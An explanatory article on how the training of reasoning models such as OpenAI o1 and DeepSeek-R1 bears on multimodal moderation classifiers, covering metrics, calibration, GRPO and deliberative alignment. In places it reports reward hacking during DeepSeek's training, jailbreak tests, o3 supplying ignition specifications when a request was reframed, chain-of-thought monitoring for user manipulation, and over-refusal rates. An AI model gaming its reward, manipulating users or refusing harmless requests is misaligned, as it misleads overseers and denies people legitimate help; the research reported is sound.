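# Reasoning models such as OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and what their training recipes imply for multimodal classifiers

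## How a multimodal model classifies, and how classifiers are judged

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI brought the approach to wide attention with o1 in 2024, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published the recipe for a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Both models made large gains in mathematics and programming. A multimodal classifier has the narrower task of assigning a label from a fixed list, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", to an image, a video or a post that combines picture and text. Online platforms use such classifiers to moderate uploads. AI companies use them as guard models, which check the inputs or outputs of another AI system for harmful content.

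Researchers and companies have since trained classifiers with the methods behind o1 and R1. Whether this helps depends partly on how a classifier arrives at its label and partly on what counts as a good classifier.

### Two kinds of classifier

A conventional classifier has an encoder, which turns the picture and the text into a vector (a list of numbers that summarises their content), and a small output layer, which turns the vector into a score. The usual encoder for memes is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025) feeds CLIP vectors to a simple classification layer, while *MemeCLIP* (2024) adds lightweight adapters meant to preserve what CLIP already encodes. In the simplest case the score is σ(w·v + b), where v is the vector, w and b are fitted to labelled examples, and σ maps the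 result to between 0 and 1. The output layer fixes the list of labels, so adding a category requires new training.

A generative multimodal model writes its label as text. It consists of an image encoder, a language model and a small network, called the projector, that connects them. The projector converts the encoder's output into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, and the language model then predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To classify an input, an operator puts a question in the prompt and reads the answer. The operator can change the question without retraining the model. Google's four-billion-parameter image filter in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) takes the safety policy as part of the prompt. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter classifier that takes any yes/no question about a text or image, and an instruction on how strict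 to be.

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok, compared the two designs on 50,000 videos that an earlier filter had flagged as risky. The conventional classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of detection and precision, defined below) of 36.8%. LLaVA, an open generative model, scored 31.3% without further training, 36.7% after training on video captions, and 61.3% after further training on moderation labels. The generative format brought no advantage on its own, and most of the gain came with the labels. The model produced no written reasoning and answered with a single token, yes or no.

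### From label tokens to a score

A bare "yes" is not much use to a moderation team that wants to choose how cautious to be. Fortunately the model computes more than the word it prints. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a number, the logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. *Shieldstral* keeps only the logits of "yes" and "no" and turns them into a score:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

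If the logit for "yes" is 2.0 and the logit for "no" is 0.5, the score is about 0.82. The classifier flags the item if the score passes a threshold. *Shieldstral* sets the threshold at 0.5, which would flag this item. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms could set it at 0.9, which would let the item through. ShieldGemma 2 adds two settings to the formula: a temperature that divides the log-probabilities and a constant that pulls every score towards one half.

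The same method works when a model reasons first. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) let the model finish its reasoning, append the opening of the answer field, and read the label probabilities at that point. The score then depends on the reasoning the model happened to write as well as on the item, which matters a good deal when false alarms must be rare.

### Chain of thought and the training methods

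A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before giving its answer. It can affect the answer because a language model predicts each token from everything before it. In direct classification, the label y depends only on the input x, whereas in reason-then-classify, the model first writes reasoning z about x and then draws y from p(y | x, z). Asking for reasoning in the prompt is often enough to produce some. Each extra token requires another step of computation, so a classifier that writes a paragraph of reasoning before its one-word label takes many times more computation to run.

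In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce target outputs that someone has prepared. For a target of several tokens, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where y* is the target text. If the target is the single token "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; at a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and the correction is correspondingly larger. The target may also contain written reasoning followed by the label. Developers call this a cold start when they do it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with thousands of examples for R1.

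Reinforcement learning does not require target text. The model samples its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses verifiable rewards for reasoning problems, which means that fixed rules check whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. It adds a reward for following the required format. R1's algorithm, GRPO, compares each sampled answer with others to the same question. For a classifier, the obvious rule gives 1 if the label matches the annotators' label and 0 if not. This rule does not require a chain of thought, so a model that answers in one word can earn the same reward as one that reasons first.

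Distillation means training a model on outputs written by another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek used it to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models, and Google used it for ShieldGemma 2. Gemini 2 Flash, a larger model, broke each decision into sub-problems before labelling the training images, and another language model shortened the resulting rationales. Half the training examples asked for only a yes or no, and the other half asked for a label with a rationale. In use, the classifier's score comes from the yes and no tokens alone, so a classifier can be trained on reasoning without writing any when it runs.

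### One meme, classified two ways

*Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) reproduces a hateful meme that pairs a picture of a man in traditional attire with a caption containing the word "blast". Neither the picture nor the caption is objectionable alone, but together they make "blast" mean an explosion and present the man as a racist stereotype. The same caption would be harmless with a picture of friends dancing at a concert.

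A direct classifier receives the picture, the caption and the question, and immediately returns a score for "hateful". The network has to connect the man with the second meaning of "blast" within that one step. A model that reasons first might write that "blast" can mean a good time or an explosion, that the picture of this man suggests the second meaning, that the joke ties an ethnic group to bombing, and that the moderation policy forbids such attacks, before writing "hateful". It might instead settle on the first meaning and give the wrong label as a result.

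The meme comes from a dataset that Kiela, Firooz and colleagues built at Facebook around such swaps and described in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020). They call the harmless variants benign confounders. Their best-known example, a skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today", is mean but not hate speech under their definition, which requires an attack on people for a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or disability. On a test set where guessing scores 50%, a text-only classifier got 62.8% right and an image-only one about 53%. The best classifier that used both reached 69.5%, compared with 84.7% for trained human annotators.

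Some widely available filters do not try to detect harm that arises from a picture and its overlaid text together. Google says such harm is outside ShieldGemma 2's scope. OpenAI's free moderation service accepts images but checks for hate only in text, and it returns a hate score of zero for an image sent alone.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a platform tests a classifier on 1,000 posts, of which 100 violate its moderation policy.

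| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, which here is (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%. That is only 3.5 percentage points above the 90% that a classifier would score by passing every post. If one post in a hundred were a violation, the same classifier would score 99% "despite being useless", as Google points out in its introductory machine-learning course.

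Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision starts from the flags: of the 125 flagged posts, 80 really violate the policy, which makes 64%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

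or 71% in this example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot buy a high F1 by flagging everything. Some studies report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes. The acceptable posts have an F1 of 96%, so macro F1 here is 84%, a much more flattering figure for the same decisions.

Raising the threshold usually produces fewer false alarms but more missed violations. Researchers therefore sometimes fix the false positive rate, for instance at 1%, and report recall at that rate.

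Precision and F1 also depend on what share of posts violate the policy. If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 5%, but only 100 posts in 10,000 are violations, the same classifier flags 80 violating posts and 495 acceptable ones. Precision falls to 14% and F1 to 24%. An F1 score from a benchmark where half the items are hateful is therefore a poor guide to precision on a platform where hardly any are.

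### Calibration

A classifier can rank posts well and still give them misleading confidence scores. It is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If half the predictions have 95% confidence and 85% accuracy, and the other half have 65% confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is 7.5%.

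Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration error of nine text-only guard models on twelve benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average errors were 14.4% on user prompts and 11.4% on model responses, and several models gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence. WildGuard classified prompts designed to evade safeguards well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its calibration error on them was 34.9%.

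Temperature scaling, a common way to correct miscalibrated scores, divides the logits by a constant. For a yes/no classifier, this changes the scores but not their order, so it can make a score of 0.8 correspond to an 80% chance of a violation but cannot better separate violations from acceptable posts. Calibration also has to be maintained. OpenAI said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that its scores now represented the probability of a violation more accurately, but in its current guide it warns developers that policies built on those scores may need recalibration as the underlying model changes.

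### Why the recipe might not carry over

Classification often lacks the long derivations and program-checkable answers of the problems that made o1 and R1 famous. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, argue that text classification relies mostly on meaning and context, which do not break naturally into deductive steps. They tested seven prompting strategies on ten language models and five datasets. Ordinary chain of thought typically added one to three percentage points on the larger models, while many of the strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. This agrees with the finding in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic.

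Neither result rules out that thinking helps with harder labels. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) compared models with their thinking mode on and off. Thinking improved fine-grained emotion labelling in 12 of 14 comparisons, but results were mixed on simpler sentiment tasks. The hateful meme above looks more like the harder case, because it has a double meaning and relies on an unstated stereotype. All three studies concern text and vary how a model answers, so they don't show what reinforcement learning on the labels themselves would do.

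The short list of labels also makes training harder, because bad reasoning will often reach the correct label by chance and receive the full reward. With two equally common labels, a random guess is right half the time. In AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a random guess is right about once in a thousand times. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that the text before it made sense.

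The labels used to judge a classifier are also open to dispute. Kiela and colleagues found only moderate agreement among their annotators, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 68.4 out of 100. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) relabelled existing memes under a single taxonomy, which changed 36% of the labels from the Hateful Memes dataset and 25% of those from MAMI, a collection of misogynous memes. Much of that change reflects a broader definition, which also covers vulgarity and political antagonism, so these percentages are not error rates. Annotators still disagree even under one definition. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that, on a dataset of text posts, a classifier trained on majority votes was right on about 80% of the posts that annotators agreed on and 58% of the disputed ones. A rule can verify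 that a model's label matches the recorded one, but the recorded label may reflect a narrow majority vote under a policy that another platform would reject.

The recipes also combine several ingredients that a classifier can use separately. A reward on labels can train a model that never writes any reasoning, and a prompt can elicit written reasoning without reinforcement learning. A cold start teaches a style of reasoning, but if a stronger model wrote the examples, it also passes on some of that model's knowledge, and a later gain may come more from that knowledge than from the reward. Long chains of thought use extra computation at inference, and writing several chains and taking a vote uses even more. An experiment that compares a fully trained reasoning model with a plain fine-tuned classifier changes all of these at once. Separating their effects requires narrower comparisons, such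 as the same reward with and without written reasoning, or the same trained model with its reasoning switched on and off.

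## OpenAI o1: reinforcement learning on chains of thought

OpenAI introduced o1 on September 12, 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), describes the training in a few sentences. A large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to make better use of its chain of thought. The model learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and change approach when the current one was failing. The announcement does not specify the algorithm, the reward, the training problems or the size of the model.

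The general mechanism is well known from other work. For a question x, a sampled chain of thought z and an answer y, the simplest training step follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log p(z, y \mid x) \right].$$

The reward r depends only on the answer, but the log-probability covers every token of the reasoning too. If two of eight attempts at a problem are right, the step makes both chains more probable, including any checking or backtracking they contain. Nobody has to write examples of checking for the model to copy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that supervised fine-tuning has the same form, with the weight fixed at 1 for every token of the target text. OpenAI did not say whether o1's rewards were verifiable or came from a model of human preferences.

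OpenAI also kept o1's chains of thought private and showed users only a summary written by the model. It wanted to be able to monitor the raw chain, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the chain to comply with policies or please users, and it did not want to show users a chain without such training. It also cited competitive advantage. Because the chains were private, outside developers could not distil o1's raw reasoning into a smaller classifier, though they could later do this with R1's.

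### Benchmark results and computation

These were the main results in 2024, with one answer per question:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| MMMU (academic questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% |
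| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 63.8% | 73.9% |

On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By April 2025, o4-mini, a small successor to o1, had scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME when it could run Python code, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools*.

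The gains varied widely by task. On MMLU, where many questions test knowledge more than derivation, o1 gained less than three points, and o1-preview scored higher than o1, at 92.3%. The gain was small partly because GPT-4o's score left less room for improvement. But human raters showed a similar pattern on open-ended prompts. They strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some natural language tasks. Classifying a post is more like those language tasks than like solving AIME problems.

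OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with computation, both in training and at the time of use. Its two charts put computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation. At the time of use, o1 can use more computation by thinking for longer or by generating several answers, from which one is chosen. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's AIME score from 74.4% to 83.3%, and choosing from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. On GPQA Diamond, taking the most common of 64 answers added only 0.7 points.

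Voting is less promising when there are only two labels. Wrong answers on AIME can scatter over hundreds of numbers, so the right answer can win the vote with 30% of the samples. In a yes/no task, all the wrong votes go to the same label. If a model labels a particular meme correctly in 70% of its attempts, a majority vote over three attempts raises the chance of a correct label to 78%. If it is right in only 30% of attempts, the vote lowers the chance to 22%.

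Programming offers a better way to choose among samples, because programs can be tested. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained a specialised version of o1, sampled many programs for each problem and selected 50 to submit, using public test cases, model-written tests and a learned scoring function. The system scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions picked at random. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, which was above the gold medal threshold. A moderation team has no comparable test to run on a new post, and it must choose one label without knowing which is correct.

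### From seeing images to manipulating them

The MMMU and MathVista results show that o1 could use its reasoning on questions about pictures. OpenAI called o1 the first model competitive with human experts on MMMU. But both tests contain academic problems, and the announcement has no results for labelling photographs or judging memes.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which can crop, zoom and rotate an image while reasoning, then continue from the altered image. According to OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), the models do this without using a separate vision model. They scored 95.7% on V*, a test of visual search. This could help with moderation when the evidence is small or hard to read, such as a symbol on a sleeve or an upside-down caption, but zooming in does not help determine what a legible caption means next to a particular face.

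OpenAI reported that the models sometimes performed redundant image manipulations and wrote overly long chains of thought, and that different attempts at the same problem could take different routes, some of them wrong. It said they also still made basic perception errors, which could lead to a wrong answer even when the reasoning was sound. The gains cannot be attributed to image manipulation alone, because o3 differed from o1 in other ways, including, according to The Decoder, using about ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning and for reasoning at inference.

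### Deliberative alignment

The part of o1's training closest to moderation teaches the model which requests to refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes two limitations of earlier safety training. Models had to respond instantly, even to borderline requests. They also had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples, because developers used the written policy to produce the labels but never showed it to the model. An ordinary moderation classifier that learns only from labels has the same limitations.

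The method has the following steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It collects prompts that already have a safety category, such as erotic content or illicit behaviour, and places the written policy for that category in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's message). The model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by a reply.
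3. A second model, the judge, reads the policy and filters out poor examples.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on what remains: the user's request, the chain of thought and the reply.
5. Reinforcement learning follows. The judge, still with access to the policy, scores new replies, and the scores serve as an additional reward.

Removing the policy in the fourth step is what makes the model learn it. If s is the policy text, the model produces its examples from p(z, y | x, s), but the fine-tuning loss is

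$$L = -\log p(z^*, y^* \mid x),$$

where z* and y* are the reasoning and reply that passed the filter. The policy no longer appears in the input, so the model can reproduce reasoning that cites it only by storing its content in the weights. No human has to write a chain of thought or a model reply.

OpenAI's example is a request in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along. The user asks how to take untraceable payments for an adult website so that the police cannot find him, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the text, notes that running such a site may be legal, identifies avoiding the police as the problem, and checks the policy on facilitating wrongdoing. It then refuses.

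Training the model to cite policies in its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the September announcement, in which OpenAI said it could not train policy compliance into the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor the model's reasoning, because the fine-tuning step trains in at least some policy compliance. In GPT-5's safety training, which builds on the same method, the reward models score only the prompt and the final response, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

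### How well it worked

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on internal and public tests. StrongREJECT measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious. OpenAI reported that o1 improved on both. Making a model more cautious, like lowering a classifier's threshold, would have reduced successful jailbreaks but increased needless refusals.

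The September announcement has figures for o1-preview, which OpenAI had also taught to reason about its safety rules:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe replies to ordinary harmful prompts | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Safe replies to jailbreaks and harmful edge cases | 71.4% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies to jailbreaks collected from people | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| StrongREJECT safety score (out of 100) | 22.0 | 84.0 |
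| Harmless edge cases answered, internal test | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Harmless edge cases answered, XSTest | 92.4% | 97.6% |

The gains are large on disguised harmful requests and negligible on plainly harmful ones, since GPT-4o already handled nearly all of those. On XSTest, needless refusals fell from 7.6% to 2.4%. These figures don't measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, because the test's prompts were chosen to be confusing.

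The table does not separate the effect of learning the policy from that of general reasoning ability or longer thinking, but OpenAI also ran narrower comparisons. According to the paper's introduction, as reproduced in the Chinese-language commentary *LLMs之o3*, fine-tuning gave the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning then refined its safety reasoning. Work outside OpenAI suggests that fine-tuning alone can improve safety considerably. *STAR-1* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort requests into eight safety categories, paired them with policies based on those of leading AI companies, and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each pair. This produced 41,000 combinations of request, category and policy. Fine-tuning reasoning models on just 1,000 selected examples improved their safety by 40% on average across four benchmarks and reduced their reasoning ability by about 1%.

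In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the results but pointed out that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models without this training, so new attacks might target the chain of thought itself. His larger worry was that the method only teaches a model to follow written rules, whether or not they are the right ones. That is a serious objection to using it as the main way to align powerful AI, but it matters less for a moderation classifier, whose job is to apply a policy someone else has written. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also presents evidence that the unsafe behaviour remaining after this training comes from the base model.

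### Refusal as a classification problem

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe conventional refusal training as a binary classification of the user's intent, and they show how it can fail even in a model that reasons. They asked o3 for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 supplied them when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although the information was the same. The printed excerpts of its reasoning suggest that o3 refused the second request because it recalled the rule on weapons, whereas in the first case it went straight to planning the calculation. A chain of thought does little to help a classifier if nothing in the input prompts it to consider the relevant rule.

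For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the reply instead of the request. One reward model scores how helpful the reply is, h, and another scores how well it complies with the policy, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product, h × s. A detailed but forbidden answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a general answer that leaves out the dangerous details 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Training therefore favors the general answer.

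Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, with two models that differed only in their safety training. Replies from the model trained with the new method were safer when the user's intent was ambiguous and about equally safe when it was clearly malicious. In the malicious cases, its safe replies also scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. The authors acknowledge that intent is partly subjective and that their intent classifier labelled some ambiguous requests as malicious.

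A platform that has to decide whether a meme breaks its rules cannot avoid the problem this way, because it needs a label for content that already exists. A well-judged refusal also does not give a moderation team the other things it needs, such as a calibrated score or a known recall at a 1% false positive rate. OpenAI trained o1 to write good replies, and its tests measured those replies. Deliberative alignment also stores the policy in the model's weights, so a platform that changed its rules would have to train the model again. OpenAI's later classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, avoids this by taking the policy from its prompt.

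### What OpenAI discloses in 2026

OpenAI has since disclosed only slightly more about how it trains its reasoning models. In the GPT-5.5 system card, from April 2026, OpenAI says that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and can produce a long internal chain of thought before responding, which is almost word for word what it said about o1. The GPT-5.6 card repeats the statement about reinforcement learning and lists broad sources of data: the public internet, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. The card has less than a page on data and training, but it gives more detail about computation at the time of use, with curves that show how performance changes as the model thinks for longer.

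In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called the card "a light read" and noted that it omits much of what Anthropic includes in its own cards. In the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI thus confirms that grading matters, but training a classifier this way requires a specific reward rule and algorithm, and the usual starting point for those is DeepSeek's paper on R1.

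## DeepSeek-R1: the published training recipe

DeepSeek published the reward rule, the algorithm and most of the settings, which OpenAI had withheld. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and had learned only to predict text from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from this base, without supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. It skipped that step because solutions written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts behind them, so a model that copies them may never learn to check. R1 added several stages to make the model suitable for general use.

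### Rewards that a program can compute

DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. The verifiable reward for a correct answer, which was either 1 or 0 on mathematics problems, had the same weight as the reward for using the markers properly. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because their correctness is difficult to determine.

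The training data also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, the part of the recipe closest to classification. Each question had four to eight options, and the reward depended only on whether the model picked the right one.

For all these problems, DeepSeek scored answers with fixed rules, which are harder to exploit than learned reward models (networks trained to predict how good an answer is). It had found that learned reward models encourage reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns, over a long run, to produce answers that score highly without being good.

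### GRPO term by term

For each question q, GRPO samples a group of G outputs, o₁ to o_G, each consisting of reasoning and an answer. R1-Zero's groups had 16 outputs. The algorithm turns each output's reward r_i into an advantage, which measures how much better the output did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation.

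Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big)\right],$$

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}, \qquad D_i = u_i - 1 - \ln u_i.$$

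- 𝔼 is the average over questions and sampled outputs.
- π_θ is the model in training, and θ stands for its weights. π_θ(o_i | q) is the probability it gives to output o_i.
- π_old is the slightly earlier version of the model that wrote the outputs.
- ρ_i is the ratio between the two probabilities. It is 1 if nothing has changed and 2 if training has doubled the output's probability.
- The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and min takes the lower of the two products. A good output therefore earns no further credit once its probability has risen past the limit.
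- D_i is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and β sets its weight. In its formula, u_i is the probability the reference model gives to output o_i divided by the probability π_θ gives it. The penalty is 0 when the two probabilities are equal.

DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which kept the penalty light. Every 400 steps, it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, ε was 10, so an output's probability could rise elevenfold before the clip took effect. A lower ε cut off the learning signal for many tokens, and a higher one risked making training unstable. Each step used 32 questions with 16 outputs each, for a total of 512 outputs.

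The older algorithm PPO calculates advantages with a second network, the value model, which predicts the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This network is usually about as large as the model being trained, and prediction is especially hard when later steps in a long chain of thought may reverse earlier conclusions. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly matched it after careful tuning, so GRPO is attractive mainly because it needs less computation and less tuning.

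For example, suppose one of 16 answers is correct and all 16 use the markers properly, so the format reward cancels out. The mean accuracy reward is 1/16, or 0.0625. The population standard deviation, which divides by 16 rather than 15, is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or 0.242. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 = 3.87.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
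|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer to a hard problem, which is desirable if the answer came from good reasoning. If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

### What R1-Zero learned

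R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The gains were largest on hard problems. On the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, while the easier levels reached 90% to 95% early and stayed there.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favour length. Words associated with checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was rare early in training and became frequent after about step 8,000 of 10,400. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so the growth in length was not wholly spontaneous.

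The base model's pretraining may also have helped. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, as well as a lot of mathematics and code. To test whether the method works without exposure to reasoning models, it trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a smaller model released a month before o1. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. In DeepSeek's earlier attempts with other small models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, responses became longer and more repetitive but not more accurate. R1-Zero's results may therefore not carry over to a classifier of that size.

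### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought and followed formatting instructions poorly. For R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and trained it in four stages.

In the first stage, the cold start, DeepSeek collected thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero answer each one several times, and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model used these rewrites as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. This was mainly to make the reasoning pleasant to read. DeepSeek warns that the lively first-person style comes from its own design choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The same warning applies to moderators reading a classifier's explanations.

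DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, adding a reward for language consistency equal to the share of chain-of-thought words in the target language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance.

In the third stage, DeepSeek used rejection sampling, in which the model answered each reasoning prompt several times and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. This produced about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned the base model on the combined set. A final round of reinforcement learning combined the rule-based rewards with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

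DeepSeek tested the model after each stage. In the table, IF-Eval measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval estimates which replies users would prefer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MMLU | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.8% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After cold start | 59.0% | 89.1% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
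| After fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 90.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The cold-start model scored 59.0% on AIME, lower than R1-Zero, but it had received no reinforcement learning of its own. The same base model scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training. A few thousand good examples, produced with R1-Zero, accounted for most of the improvement.

The results of distillation into small models support the same conclusion. DeepSeek fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples, without any reinforcement learning. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond,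 however, it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%.

DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, which is low for large models. The estimate assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour and excludes the cost of training the base model.

### Safety rewards and reward hacking

No rule can check whether a reply is helpful or safe, so DeepSeek trained reward models after all for the final stage. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply marked as better, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. The helpfulness model scored only the final reply, while the safety model scored each response separately, including its chain of thought. The safety model, which is the part of the recipe closest to moderation, was therefore a classifier trained on labels in the conventional way.

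The final round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400. When it had trained longer against the helpfulness model, it saw reward hacking, in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. A team that trains a moderation model using another model's scores for its explanations runs the same risk.

DeepSeek's public service also has a content filter that does not use R1. A keyword list first picks out suspicious conversations. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, then checks each one against eleven written safety standards. It is prompted to analyse the reply before giving the numbers of any standards the reply breaks. DeepSeek chose V3 to balance effectiveness and efficiency. On DeepSeek's internal safety test, the filter cut R1's unsafe replies from 25.2% to 8.5% but raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%.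 With jailbreak prompts added, unsafe replies fell from 85.9% to 4.3%, and the service refused 87.3% of the time. A written policy and a request to reason first can thus produce a useful filter without reinforcement learning on moderation labels, though refusals rise considerably.

### Lucky guesses with two labels

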